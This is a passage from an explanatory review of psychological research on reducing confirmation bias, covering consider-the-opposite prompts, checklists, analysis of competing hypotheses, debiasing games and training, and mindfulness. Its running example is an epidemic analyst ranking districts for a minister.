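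The technique can also help experts. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing someone else's suggested price, which served as an anchor. Experts who heard a high price valued the car at roughly 1,000 marks more than those who heard a low one. The gap shrank to roughly 350 marks when the experts first considered reasons the suggested price might be wrong. Anchoring differs from confirmation bias, but the researchers think it works in a similar way, because a number brings to mind facts that fit it.

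Results from a later experiment on anchoring were much weaker. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants rated a supplier after seeing a high score for its past performance. Those who considered the opposite rated the supplier's costs at 5.75, against 6.21 for the others (d = −0.33), and put the chance of using the supplier again at 68% instead of 74%. The two groups' ratings of its service hardly differed. The differences in cost ratings and expected reuse are fragile because they are significant only in a one-sided test, which assumes beforehand that the effect can go only one way.

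The technique helps less when people are not very biased to begin with. *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* describes an experiment in which professional and lay judges at Swedish courts assessed how far a witness's earlier conviction should count against his credibility. Both groups showed little bias on average. Giving reasons for and against helped the professional judges slightly and did not help the lay judges.

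### The opposite, or any alternative

Less biased answers do not prove that people reasoned better. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two simpler explanations. People who face two conflicting possibilities may choose an answer halfway between them, or they may feel less certain and choose an answer near the middle of the scale.

Suppose the analyst is 80% sure that A is the worst-hit district, considers the opposite and drops to 60%. That is still far too high if B's clinics record only a fifth of its cases. If they report as thoroughly as A's, the original 80% may have been about right, and the exercise has made the judgement worse. In either case, the analyst has learned nothing new about B. A loss of confidence is most useful if it leads someone to check B's coverage.

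Considering any plausible alternative may work as well as considering the exact opposite. In three experiments from 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman asked people to explain how an event might turn out and then judge how likely various outcomes were. Some people explained one outcome and others explained two. Explaining a second outcome reduced bias even when it was not the opposite of the first. Hirt and Markman argued that considering one plausible alternative leads people to think of others.

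A specific alternative is more useful to the analyst. "C is the worst-hit district, and its clinics have stopped reporting" is easier to picture than "A is not the worst-hit district", and it gives the analyst a reason to call C. The alternative has to be plausible for the analyst to learn much from imagining it.

However, research on criminal investigations suggests that naming alternatives is not always enough. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Barbara O'Brien in which telling people to look for evidence against their own hypothesis reduced confirmation bias, but asking them for other hypotheses did not. An investigator can name a second suspect and then go back to building a case against the first.

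The two results may differ because the participants had different tasks. Hirt and Markman's participants judged how likely an outcome was, so thinking about another outcome could directly change their answer, whereas O'Brien's participants had to work with evidence about a suspect. An analyst does both, so they probably need to name another district and a piece of evidence that would distinguish between the two districts.

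### Instructions to search on both sides

Some researchers give people a more direct instruction, to look for evidence both for and against a position. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, report that such balanced instructions reduced "myside bias" from 50% to 27.5%. Their review concerns how people understand rules found by machine learning, but the figures come from Christopher Wolfe and Anne Britt's 2008 study of essay writing.

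Wolfe and Britt had 86 people research a proposal and write an essay arguing for one side of it. Some received balanced instructions for their research, and others could research as they liked. An essay counted as showing myside bias if it contained nothing about the other side. The reported percentages fit groups of 40 and 46, which would mean that 11 essays in the balanced group ignored the other side, compared with 23 in the other group.

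An essay with one sentence about the other side would pass this test, so passing does not show that the writer weighed the evidence fairly. People's notes also predicted the bias in their essays, but their search patterns did not. Some people evidently found opposing information and left it out. An analyst could likewise open a report on B and never mention it in the briefing, so analysts who are told to search both sides should also be told to write down what they found on the other side.

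Lenz and colleagues tested whether similar instructions help the police. In early 2025 they recruited 293 current and future German police officers, with an average age of 25 and about three years of practical experience. The officers read about a real Dutch case in which a court convicted an innocent man, called Kees B, of attacking two children in a park. The procedure was as follows:

1. Some officers named the most likely suspect and listed the evidence against him. Others used the evidence to describe two scenarios of what might have happened.
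2. Everyone received new evidence. The attack took place between 17:15 and 17:34, and Kees B could not have reached the park before 17:27.
3. Half of each group listed how this evidence supported their earlier answer, and the other half listed how it contradicted it.
4. The officers proposed three next steps for the investigation and rated the guilt of Kees B from 0 to 100.

Neither instruction changed the guilt ratings, but officers who had described scenarios suggested more next steps based on evidence, and those who had looked for contradictions suggested more steps that could prove a theory wrong.

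The result on next steps is more interesting for an analyst, who also has to decide what to ask for next. A prompt could improve the search for information without immediately changing anyone's opinion. But the officers suggested these steps just after completing a similar exercise, so some may have continued in the same style. They also never saw what the steps would have uncovered.

The guilt ratings were a weaker test than they seem, because the case may not have created much bias for the instructions to reduce. In a pilot study, 36 people who saw only the initial evidence gave average guilt ratings of 51 for Kees B and 41 for an unknown person, a difference too small to establish a preference. Lenz and colleagues note that several earlier studies of alternative scenarios had the same problem.

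Professional habits may partly substitute for a prompt to consider the opposite, until people commit to a decision. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, gave 40 Swedish prosecutors eight scenarios in which they or a colleague had decided whether to arrest a suspect. The prosecutors then judged the suspect's statement and new, ambiguous evidence, decided whether to prosecute and chose further investigative measures. They were reasonably balanced before and during the decision to prosecute, but leaned towards guilt once they had pressed charges. Among 60 law and psychology students, those who dealt with an arrested suspect leaned towards guilt throughout.

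Lidén and colleagues tested whether changing the decision-maker reduces bias, and did not ask anyone to consider the opposite. Their results still suggest that the time to ask is before the decision becomes public, which for the analyst means before the ranking goes to the minister.

### Counterfactual thinking in groups

Groups may consider alternatives more readily if they have just thought about how an unrelated event could have turned out differently, which psychologists call counterfactual thinking. In the usual exercise, people read a short story about, for example, a woman who changes seats at a concert just before the organisers announce a prize for one of the seats. Readers naturally imagine what would have happened if she had stayed where she was, and the habit of imagining alternatives may carry over to the task that follows.

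Kray and Galinsky (2003), in *The debiasing effect of counterfactual mind-sets*, applied this to groups facing a decision modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, in which the available information made a dangerous choice look acceptable. Groups that had read a counterfactual story sought more information that could contradict their preferred choice. This finding is unusually relevant to the analyst because most experiments on considering the opposite measure how people judge evidence they already have.

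In 2004, Galinsky and Kray reported two experiments in which groups of three discussed a murder mystery. Groups that had first read a counterfactual story talked more about facts that only one member knew and were better at identifying the murderer. The effect was the same whether the story led readers to imagine a better outcome or a worse one. Galinsky and Kray concluded that imagining alternatives helps, whatever the alternatives are.

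The method would be easy to use, because a team leader could read out a story in a minute without accusing anyone of bias. But it might not work as well in a crisis room, where people have urgent work and may not see why they are hearing about a concert. Liljenquist, Galinsky and Kray (2004) also found both benefits and liabilities when they compared people who entered this state of mind alone with those who did so as a group. A direct question about the ranking seems safer, because the team would still know what to check even if the question did not change how they think.

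### How far practice carries over

People can get better at considering the opposite on problems like those they have practised. In *'Consider the Opposite'*, Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020) registered their analysis plan in advance and divided 132 university students into five groups. One group received no treatment, one watched an instructional video, and one watched the video and practised. The other two practised and received feedback, either the correct answers alone or fully worked examples.

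Students who received feedback did better on later confirmation-bias problems than those who did not, and the two kinds of feedback worked about equally well. But in a further analysis, the researchers found no difference between any of the groups on problems involving other biases. They ran this analysis because some of their tests, especially the first, measured the students' ability unreliably.

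A second preregistered study, *Teaching on video as an instructional strategy to reduce confirmation bias*, gave 141 Dutch student teachers written instruction, practice and feedback. Some then prepared a lesson on confirmation bias, others also taught that lesson on video, and the rest studied the material again. Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in all three groups, and the groups did not differ on test problems involving other biases. Since everyone received the basic instruction, some of the improvement may have come from taking the same kind of test twice.

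*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) evaluated a workshop for students and professionals who design software, and confirmation bias was the only bias that did not decrease significantly. It therefore seems unwise to teach an analyst the technique once and rely on them to remember it in the next epidemic, whereas a question printed on the ranking form would remind them to use it.

### When the list gets too long

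Asking for many reasons against a ranking, rather than one, may backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found this kind of effect in 2002 when they studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one "knew it all along", which Roese and Vohs (2012) describe in fields such as accounting, public policy and law. Participants read about a historical war and listed ways it could have ended differently. Those who had to list ten found this difficult, and the exercise increased their hindsight bias.

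The likely reason is that people take difficulty in thinking of arguments as a sign that the case is weak. An analyst who has to list ten reasons why A might not be the worst-hit district may think of three and get stuck. If they conclude that the case against A must be weak, they will finish the exercise more confident in the ranking than before. A deadline would probably make this worse, because listing reasons in a hurry is hard even when good ones exist.

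This result calls for some caution because journals later retracted several of Sanna's other papers over invalid data, but the idea behind it has independent support. In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz and other colleagues asked people to remember either six or twelve times they had been assertive. People asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had come up with more examples.

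The analyst should therefore ask for one or two reasons. It may also help to provide an example. Siebert and Siebert did this when they tested a version of the technique after retracting false information. They told participants that the opposite hypothesis might be true, asked for at least three arguments in its favour and gave one as an example.

### Versions for urgent and high-stakes work

Emergency doctors face a problem similar to the analyst's, because they often form a diagnosis within minutes and then must decide whether to keep looking. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed "cognitive forcing strategies", rules that make a doctor consider alternatives at a set point. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on an X-ray must look for a second before putting the image away. Kliegr and colleagues note that Croskerry and others distinguish such forcing functions from education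 and workplace changes.

Unlike general advice, a rule like this specifies both when to check and what to look for. Broader versions have performed poorly. Eoin O'Sullivan and Susie Schofield (2019) tested a set of prompts called SLOW, one of which asks what would follow if the opposite were true. In their online trial, 76 doctors and medical students worked through cases designed to mislead them. Those who used the prompts averaged 2.8 correct cases and those who did not averaged 3.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors in separate interviews still felt the prompts made them more accurate, so a team's enthusiasm for such a tool is poor evidence that it works.

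Checklists of specific actions have done much better. In a 2013 experiment, Alexander Arriaga, Atul Gawande and colleagues had 17 operating-theatre teams deal with 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest or severe bleeding. The teams missed 6% of the essential steps when they had checklists and 23% when they did not. The checklists were not meant to reduce confirmation bias, but the results show that people can follow written prompts in an emergency, at least when the prompts specify exactly what to do. An example is "compare the months covered by each file", as opposed to a general warning like "beware of bias".

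Benjamin Brooks and colleagues (2020) developed an aide memoire, a short written reminder, to help senior disaster managers deal with cognitive biases. It is the closest of these tools to the analyst's work. Their paper describes its development, but there appears to be no controlled comparison of disaster decisions made with and without it. The results with doctors are a reason to run such a comparison before relying on the aide memoire.

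Intelligence agencies use a much more thorough method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists all plausible hypotheses, compares each piece of evidence with every hypothesis, and keeps the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. For the epidemic, part of the table might look like this:

| Evidence | A is worst hit | B is worst hit | C is worst hit |
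|---|---|---|---|
| A reported 60 cases, B 40 and C none | Fits | Fits if B under-reports | Fits if C has stopped reporting |
| Clinics record 80% of cases in A and 20% in B | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| A visit to C finds few patients | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |

The first row contains the numbers that put A at the top of the ranking, but it fits all three hypotheses. The second and third rows count against A and C, which leaves B. Filling in the table helps the analyst see that coverage figures or a visit to C would settle the question, while more case counts of the same kind would not.

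The table also doesn't show how strong the evidence is or whether reports are independent. A count of 60 against 40 is still mild evidence for A when nobody knows the coverage, but marking it "fits" gives it equal weight as evidence for B. If an analyst adds three reports that repeat the same figure, a simple count of conflicts will include them as three separate findings.

Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that the method reduced confirmation bias only among people without professional experience of intelligence analysis. In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without it. Those who used it did not follow all of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

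Of these methods, only the operating-theatre checklists seem to have been tested on people who had to act while an emergency unfolded. The following table gives rough estimates, not taken from the experiments, of what each method would require of an analyst ranking a dozen districts.

| Method | Main test | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| One question about the opposite | Judging research on the death penalty | 1 minute |
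| Two written reasons against the ranking | Negotiating a legal settlement | 3 minutes |
| Short set of general prompts | Online medical cases | 2 minutes |
| Checklist of specific actions | Simulated emergencies in an operating theatre | 1 minute, plus the actions |
| Searching on both sides | Writing an essay | 20 minutes for each extra report |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Intelligence analysts' exercises | 10 minutes for 40 cells at 15 seconds each, plus reading |

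With an hour left, the analyst would have time for any of these, although a search on both sides could cover only two or three extra reports. With ten minutes left, only a single question or a short checklist is realistic. Kliegr and colleagues report that slowing down and delaying the final judgement have reduced confirmation bias in several studies, but a minister who needs the ranking by noon may not allow either.

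### A one-minute version

The analyst could use the following version just before sending the ranking. It combines a specific alternative with a search for evidence, as research on police investigations suggests, and requires only one answer so that the analyst does not get stuck.

1. **Ten seconds.** Write down the present view: "A is the worst-hit district."
2. **Twenty seconds.** Ask: "If A were the wrong district, which file would show it?" Name one file, such as the reporting rates for B's clinics.
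3. **Fifteen seconds.** Write down what result would change the ranking. In the earlier example, B moves ahead of A if its coverage is less than two thirds of A's.
4. **Fifteen seconds.** Open the file, or ask a named colleague to check it by a set time.

The minute is enough time to ask the question, but the work that follows takes longer. Looking up a reporting rate may take another two minutes, and merging several files could take twenty. If the check would take too long, the analyst can send the ranking first and finish the check afterwards.

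In The Hague, the second step would have pointed the analysts to their colleagues' files, which held the missing cases for Niprusxem. They already knew that the files differed, so naming a colleague to merge them might have helped more than the question. The question could also have led the analysts who saw only an empty column for bed numbers to ask whether anyone else had the figures.

Researchers have not tested this version, and it could fail if the analyst names a file that is easy to open but unlikely to change anything. The third step partly guards against this, since an analyst who cannot say what result would change the ranking has chosen the wrong file. At the second step, the analyst may sometimes find that no file would show the mistake, because the silent districts have sent nothing. The analyst should then use the remaining time to telephone a clinic in one of those districts.

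## Training people to recognise and resist bias

Analysts can train in a quiet month, so training, unlike a prompt on a form, takes no time while the minister is waiting. But they then have to remember the lesson in the next epidemic and notice, without a reminder, that it applies. Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Training to reduce cognitive bias may improve decision making after all* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024), thought that very long training might teach people to reason when something cues them to, but that "the world doesn't provide cues".

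### What the training contains

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff distinguished four ways to train people: tell them about a bias, teach them which way it pushes their judgement, give them feedback on their own answers, and coach them at length. A warning beside a dataset uses the first method and perhaps the second. In a study funded by an American intelligence research agency, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (*Debiasing Decisions*, 2015) compared a computer game that used all four methods with a video that covered the first two and suggested some strategies.

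In the 30-minute video, a narrator defines three biases, including confirmation bias, and suggests ways to avoid them, while actors show what the biases look like. The game takes about an hour. The player searches for a missing neighbour, and each of the three levels works like this:

1. The player makes decisions on limited evidence, in situations that tend to bring out the biases.
2. Experts explain the biases and give real examples, such as the mistaken conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.
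3. The player rates how biased they were during the level, then learns how biased their decisions actually were.
4. The player solves practice problems and immediately finds out which answers were wrong.

The third step directly addresses the bias blind spot by giving players a record of their decisions to compare with their impression of themselves.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes the three kinds of puzzle that the game uses to teach people about confirmation bias. In the first, players test a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and learn to look for a P without a Q. To test the assumption that badly hit districts report many cases, an analyst would look for a badly hit district that reports few. In the second, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, and players must find out whether the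 honey was responsible. They learn to bake it again with sugar instead of honey and change nothing else. In the third, players who suspect that someone is an extravert learn to ask questions that would reveal an introvert.

These are lessons in testing a hypothesis. The first two would help an analyst in many situations, but the third is that a positive test is a mistake, which is often untrue. None of the three puzzles requires players to choose between supporting and opposing reports after a decision, so the game gives them no direct practice in the search that produces selective exposure.

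### Games and videos compared

Morewedge and colleagues recruited 278 people in Pittsburgh and randomly assigned them to the game or the video. Participants took tests of bias before the training, immediately afterwards and online eight weeks later. A separate test, scored from 0 to 100, measured how well they could recognise the biases and tell them apart. Of those recruited, 243 completed the laboratory session and 196 completed the follow-up.

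| Measure | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in confirmation bias, immediately (d) | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| Reduction in confirmation bias, after eight weeks (d) | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Knowledge of biases, before training | 36 | 35 |
| Knowledge of biases, immediately after | 59 | 69 |
| Knowledge of biases, after eight weeks | 48 | 51 |

Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better at recognising biases than people who had played the game, but worse at avoiding them. This is some of the best evidence that recognising a bias and resisting it are separate skills. Players had feedback and practice, but they also spent twice as long on the training, so the result does not show which of these made the difference.

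The game's effect on confirmation bias had fallen by about half after eight weeks. The game's effect sizes appear to have been calculated by dividing the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes rather than of their scores, so they are not strictly comparable with the d of 0.36 that Hart and colleagues found for selective exposure.

Morewedge and colleagues tested six kinds of confirmation-bias problem, three of which the game taught. Immediately after the game, players had improved about equally on both sets (d = 0.78 for the taught problems and 0.79 for the others). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught problems and 0.65 on the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the training generalised, but it is odd that the improvement lasted better on problems the game did not cover. They also count a 1968 card puzzle by Peter Wason as untaught,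 whereas Sellier and colleagues list it among the game's lessons.

Repeated testing could explain some of the improvement on both sets. Everyone in the experiment received training, so no group took only the tests. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment that included people who watched an unrelated video. These people were less biased eight weeks later than just after the video, although the games had a larger effect. Practice with the tests therefore probably inflates the figures for both the game and the training video, but it cannot easily explain the gap between them.

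### An unannounced decision

Sellier and colleagues tested whether the game improves a decision that people do not connect with the training. Graduate business students at HEC Paris each signed up for one of several game sessions held over 20 days and played for 80 to 100 minutes. They also solved a business case, Carter Racing, in a regular class with a different teacher. Students who happened to play the game before solving the case formed the trained group, and those who played it afterwards formed the untrained group. The trained students played the game an average of 18 days before the case.

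In the case, each student leads a motor-racing team on a cold day. The team can race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, with no apparent pattern. A second shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students who compare the two can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold.

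The case resembles the analyst's problem because the first graph is a skewed sample that omits every race in which the engine held. But the students could correct for this much more easily, since they had the missing races in front of them. The case also does not test how people use data they know to be biased, because nobody told the students that the first graph was misleading on its own.

Trained students were less likely to race. Sellier and colleagues also compared only those students who had played the game shortly before or after the case:

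| Time between game and case | Students | Trained students who raced | Untrained students who raced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 290 | 58.8% | 72.2% |
| Up to 3 days | 94 | 48.0% | 72.7% |
| Up to 2 days | 75 | 48.0% | 76.0% |
| Up to 1 day | 50 | 50.0% | 85.7% |

The article as first printed gave the reduction as 29%, and Sellier and colleagues repeated that figure in their 2024 summary, but it does not match their data. The shares for all students give a reduction of (72.2 − 58.8)/72.2, or about 19%, which is also the figure now in the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the Association for Psychological Science's website. The absolute difference is 13.4 percentage points, or one better decision for every seven or eight students trained. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 25 points.

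The students chose their own sessions, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the training game could have caused this. The training effect remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores, grades and work experience. It also grew as they narrowed the time window, but it would probably have shrunk if early and late volunteers were different kinds of people.

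This is reasonable evidence against a selection effect, but the narrowest comparison is fragile. Its reported statistics are consistent with 36 trained students and only 14 untrained ones, 12 of whom raced. If one of those 12 had chosen not to race, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis.

It is less clear what the training changed. In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). They also gave no more attention to temperature. If the game had taught them to combine the two graphs, temperature should have come up more often.

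The training may have just made students more cautious, which happened to be the right response in this case. Sellier and colleagues considered this explanation and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that confidence did not explain the effect of training. However, confidence in a decision is different from willingness to take a risk. A second version of the case, in which the data favoured racing, would have been a better check. General caution would not help the analyst much, because they have to put some district first.

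### National risk analysts

Heerma van Voss and colleagues tried a shorter course on people whose work is closer to the analyst's. Their experiment, which found less confirmation bias among 71 national risk analysts than among 118 master's students, also measured what training did for each group. The analysts took part at a conference in autumn 2022 and the students during their courses:

1. Participants had 40 minutes to answer a first questionnaire, with puzzles about testing rules and identifying causes.
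2. They heard a 15-minute scripted lecture on cognitive biases.
3. After a ten-minute break, they worked through Carter Racing together, this time as a lesson about confirmation bias.
4. They had 30 minutes to answer a second questionnaire with similar puzzles.

Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed both questionnaires; several other analysts missed one because of work. Both groups showed less confirmation bias the second time, on questions about national risk and on general ones. Students did not improve significantly more than analysts on the risk questions, although the researchers had expected them to because they had more room to improve. The overall improvement converts roughly to a d of 0.35, which is close to the immediate effect of the video in Pittsburgh and about a third of the game's.

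The experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much of this improvement came from the training. Half of the participants received the two sets of puzzles in reverse order, so an easier second set does not explain it. But people may do better on a second attempt at similar puzzles even without training. The participants had also just heard a lecture about bias, so they could guess what the second questionnaire was testing, a hint that an analyst in an epidemic would not have. They answered that questionnaire straight after the lesson, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the improvement lasted even a day.

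Prior knowledge of cognitive biases made no significant difference to participants' first scores. This fits the results from Pittsburgh, where the people who knew most were not the least biased. The finding is weak evidence on its own, because only 38 participants reported such knowledge, and a comparison with so few people could easily miss a benefit smaller than half a standard deviation.

The bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than the average person, was also unrelated to confirmation bias. Analysts and students both showed it, and the training reduced it slightly. But people with a small blind spot did no better on the puzzles, and people whose blind spot shrank did not improve more than others (all correlations were below 0.1).

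The puzzles may be too crude to reveal a weak relationship. People's confirmation-bias scores on general questions and on national-risk questions correlated at only 0.19, so avoiding the bias on one set was a weak predictor of avoiding it on the other. Either score may be a poor predictor of how someone allocates treatment centres. Solving a puzzle about a rule in a quiet seminar room also requires no search for information and puts nobody's reputation at stake.

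### Retention and transfer

Training is useful only if its effects last (retention) and carry over to different problems (transfer). Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, or that tested transfer to realistic decisions outside the training. They found only 12 studies, and 11 of these used games or videos, most of them on the same few biases.

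Several games reduced confirmation bias for eight weeks, and playing twice often helped more than playing once. Videos did worse, and in some experiments did not reduce confirmation bias at all. In one comparison of several games, however, their advantage over a video about the same biases had disappeared after 12 weeks.

Only the Paris experiment met the reviewers' standard for transfer, and they suggest that even there students may have learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses and kept their broader tendency to favour what they already believed. This is a fair objection, although a trick that comes to mind 18 days later without a reminder would still be useful. The reviewers also treat 19% as the share of students who showed transfer, but it is the relative reduction in racing, and the absolute difference is smaller.

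The Paris results are weak evidence about how long the benefit of training lasts. Among the trained students, 57 had played the game 43 to 52 days before the case, and 63.2% of them chose to race. The rest had played at most 11 days before, and 56.8% of them chose to race. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these two groups, but by a rough calculation the 63.2% is not significantly different from the untrained group's 72.2% either. The benefit may have lasted six weeks, or much of it may have faded by then.

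A larger, later review by Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies the reviewers could pool for the main result, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). At that effect size, the average trained student shows less bias than about 60% of untrained students. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the reviewers also found some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

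According to a summary from the University of Queensland (2025), training on a range of biases helped most. But the review it summarises calls for more research into which teaching methods work best, and leaves open whether the benefits extend to decisions outside the classroom.

The longest-lasting results come from a much longer course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed 113 students who took a semester of critical thinking and 284 who took other philosophy courses. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar, gets acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Once students had agreed that this was poor reasoning and committed to a rule about it, they spent the rest of the semester applying the rule to harder cases, such as whether capital punishment works. When they failed to apply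 it, the teacher reminded them that they had agreed to it.

Sixteen months after the course, Bishop and colleagues asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly certain facts supported a flawed conclusion. On a question about the sunk cost fallacy (letting money or effort already spent influence a decision), trained students averaged 1.86 and the others 4.17. Trained students also did better on questions about causation, opportunity costs and regression to the mean.

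The course did not test confirmation bias, and students chose whether to take it. Only 94 of the 397 students, 28 of them trained, answered the final survey, which used the same format as the earlier tests. Still, the method addresses a problem that the analyst shares with many people, who accept a rule in an easy case but fail to recognise a harder case where it applies. The analyst's footnote about missing districts is an example.

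### Deadlines and data known to be skewed

None of these trials tested whether training helps people decide under a deadline or use data they know to be biased. Korteling and colleagues mention no such test in their summaries of the 12 studies either. The risk analysts' questionnaires had time limits, but these were the same for everyone, and the researchers did not study their effect.

A deadline could make training either more or less valuable. Looking for evidence against a ranking is an extra step, and hurried people tend to search less. But if they have rehearsed that step many times, it may take little effort, and they may still be able to use it when they have no time to work out a method.

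There is reason to doubt that training helps people correct for skewed data. In Enke's experiment, practice with feedback did not help people allow for the hidden numbers, but the feedback gave only the right average, not what they had overlooked. A course for crisis analysts could point out the omission each time. It could start with an obvious case, such as a hospital that has sent no reports because it has flooded, and move on to files that are each missing different months. Whether this would work better is unknown.

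A proper trial could give analysts the split files from The Hague several weeks after training, without mentioning the connection to the training, and set a deadline for only half of the analysts. The main outcome would be whether they repaired the case counts before ranking the districts. If training reduced failures by as much as in Paris, from 72% to 59%, the researchers would need about 190 trained and 190 untrained people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need considerably more people to find out whether a deadline changes the effect of training. The 71 risk analysts were more than half of those in their country, so the trial would have to recruit across several countries or begin with students.

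## Mindfulness

Debiasing courses teach people rules for testing their ideas, whereas mindfulness exercises are meant to change how people pay attention so that they judge everything more fairly. Paulus and colleagues recommend this approach, which they call "mindful debiasing", for crisis work. They proposed it after seeing the results of their experiment in The Hague and left testing it to future researchers.

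### Two kinds of mindfulness

Psychologists use "mindfulness" for two things. One comes from Buddhist meditation and means paying attention to the present moment, for example to one's breathing, without judging what one notices. People usually develop it through regular practice. The other comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and means actively noticing new things, drawing new distinctions and considering more than one perspective. It requires no meditation, and Langer believes people can enter this state almost at once.

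An analyst who meditates might notice a worry about district B and let it pass, whereas one who is mindful in Langer's sense would look for something new about B, such as the fact that all its reports come from one clinic. Evidence that one habit works is therefore weak evidence that the other does. Thiedmann, Dejardin and colleagues (2025) found that other researchers had frequently cited an experiment on Langer's method as evidence for mindfulness in general (*Brief Online Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness Interventions Neither Improve Socio-Cognitive Mindfulness nor Cognitive Biases*). Paulus and colleagues use Langer's definition, so experiments with breathing exercises do not directly test their proposal.

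### How mindfulness might reduce confirmation bias

Paulus and colleagues expect mindfulness to help in three ways. Crises put people under stress, which makes them more prone to bias, and mindfulness may relieve some of that stress. It may also make people more aware of their own thinking, so that an analyst realises they have asked only for figures on district A. Finally, it may make people more willing to form new categories. An analyst who sorts districts into "badly hit" and "mildly hit" has nowhere to put a district that has stopped reporting. With a third category, "unknown", they would see where to look next.

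Greater awareness of one's own thinking may not be enough to prevent confirmation bias. *Reducing Choice-Blindness* suggests that regular meditation could reduce some biases by giving people better access to their own minds. But Pronin's work on the bias blind spot suggests that people who search their thoughts for bias rarely find it. Analysts who become better at introspection might therefore see their good intentions more clearly and still miss their bias.

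In The Hague, Langer's kind of mindfulness might have helped with the empty column for bed numbers, but less with the case counts, where the analysts had already noticed the problem.

### Meditation and sunk costs

The best-known evidence that meditation improves decisions concerns the sunk-cost bias, in which money or effort already spent sways a decision. Andrew Hafenbrack, Zoe Kinias and Sigal Barsade reported one correlational study and three experiments in *Debiasing the Mind Through Meditation* (2014). In one experiment, students spent 15 minutes either meditating or thinking about whatever came to mind. According to *Meditation in the Workplace* (Williams and Polito, 2022), 78% of the meditators resisted the bias, compared with 44% of the others. Hafenbrack and colleagues found the same pattern in a paid online sample.

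This could matter to an analyst who has spent three hours on a map and does not want to start again. But participants only answered yes or no to hypothetical scenarios, and someone who had become less willing to continue any project would also appear to resist sunk costs. A stronger test would include scenarios in which nobody had spent anything yet.

Williams and Polito looked for the effect among 47 office workers in Sydney, most of them from one finance company. Each worker listened to a ten-minute guided meditation and a ten-minute talk about the English countryside, at least a week apart. The researchers also ran a laboratory version. The predicted reductions in sunk-cost bias and age bias did not appear, but meditation made people more willing to help at work beyond their duties.

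The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, because the Sydney study had a shorter meditation and used a different comparison. The countryside talk seems the fairer comparison, because letting one's mind wander for a quarter of an hour may make decisions worse, in which case meditation would look helpful even if it did nothing.

### Evidence that people know to be worthless

*Mindfulness Reduces the Correspondence Bias* (Hopthrow, Hooper and colleagues, 2017) came closer to the problem of known data bias. The correspondence bias is the tendency to attribute people's behaviour to their character or opinions, even when circumstances explain it. In three experiments, students at the University of Kent read a paragraph for or against nuclear power. They learned from a written instruction that a coin toss had decided which side the writer took. They then rated the writer's own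 attitude from 1 (very opposed) to 7 (very favourable).

Before reading, some students did a five-minute mindfulness exercise, following recorded instructions to examine two raisins and eat them slowly, with full attention to the texture and taste. The comparison groups ate raisins without this guidance, did nothing, or ate raisins while counting arrows in a grid, which required attention to detail. The table shows the gap between the average ratings of writers who argued for nuclear power and those who argued against it. The gap should have been close to zero, because a coin toss decided which side each writer argued, regardless of the writer's opinion.

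| Experiment | Students analysed | Comparison | Gap after mindfulness | Gap in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | Ate raisins | 3.60 | 4.62 |
| 2 | 108 | Did nothing | 3.11 | 4.36 |
| 3 | 168 | Ate raisins | 3.70 | 4.15 |
| 3 | 168 | Counted arrows | 3.70 | 4.78 |

Even if mindfulness caused the whole difference, it removed at most 29% of the error. Students who had just done a mindfulness exercise, in which they paid close attention to a raisin, still treated the paragraph as strong evidence of the writer's opinion.

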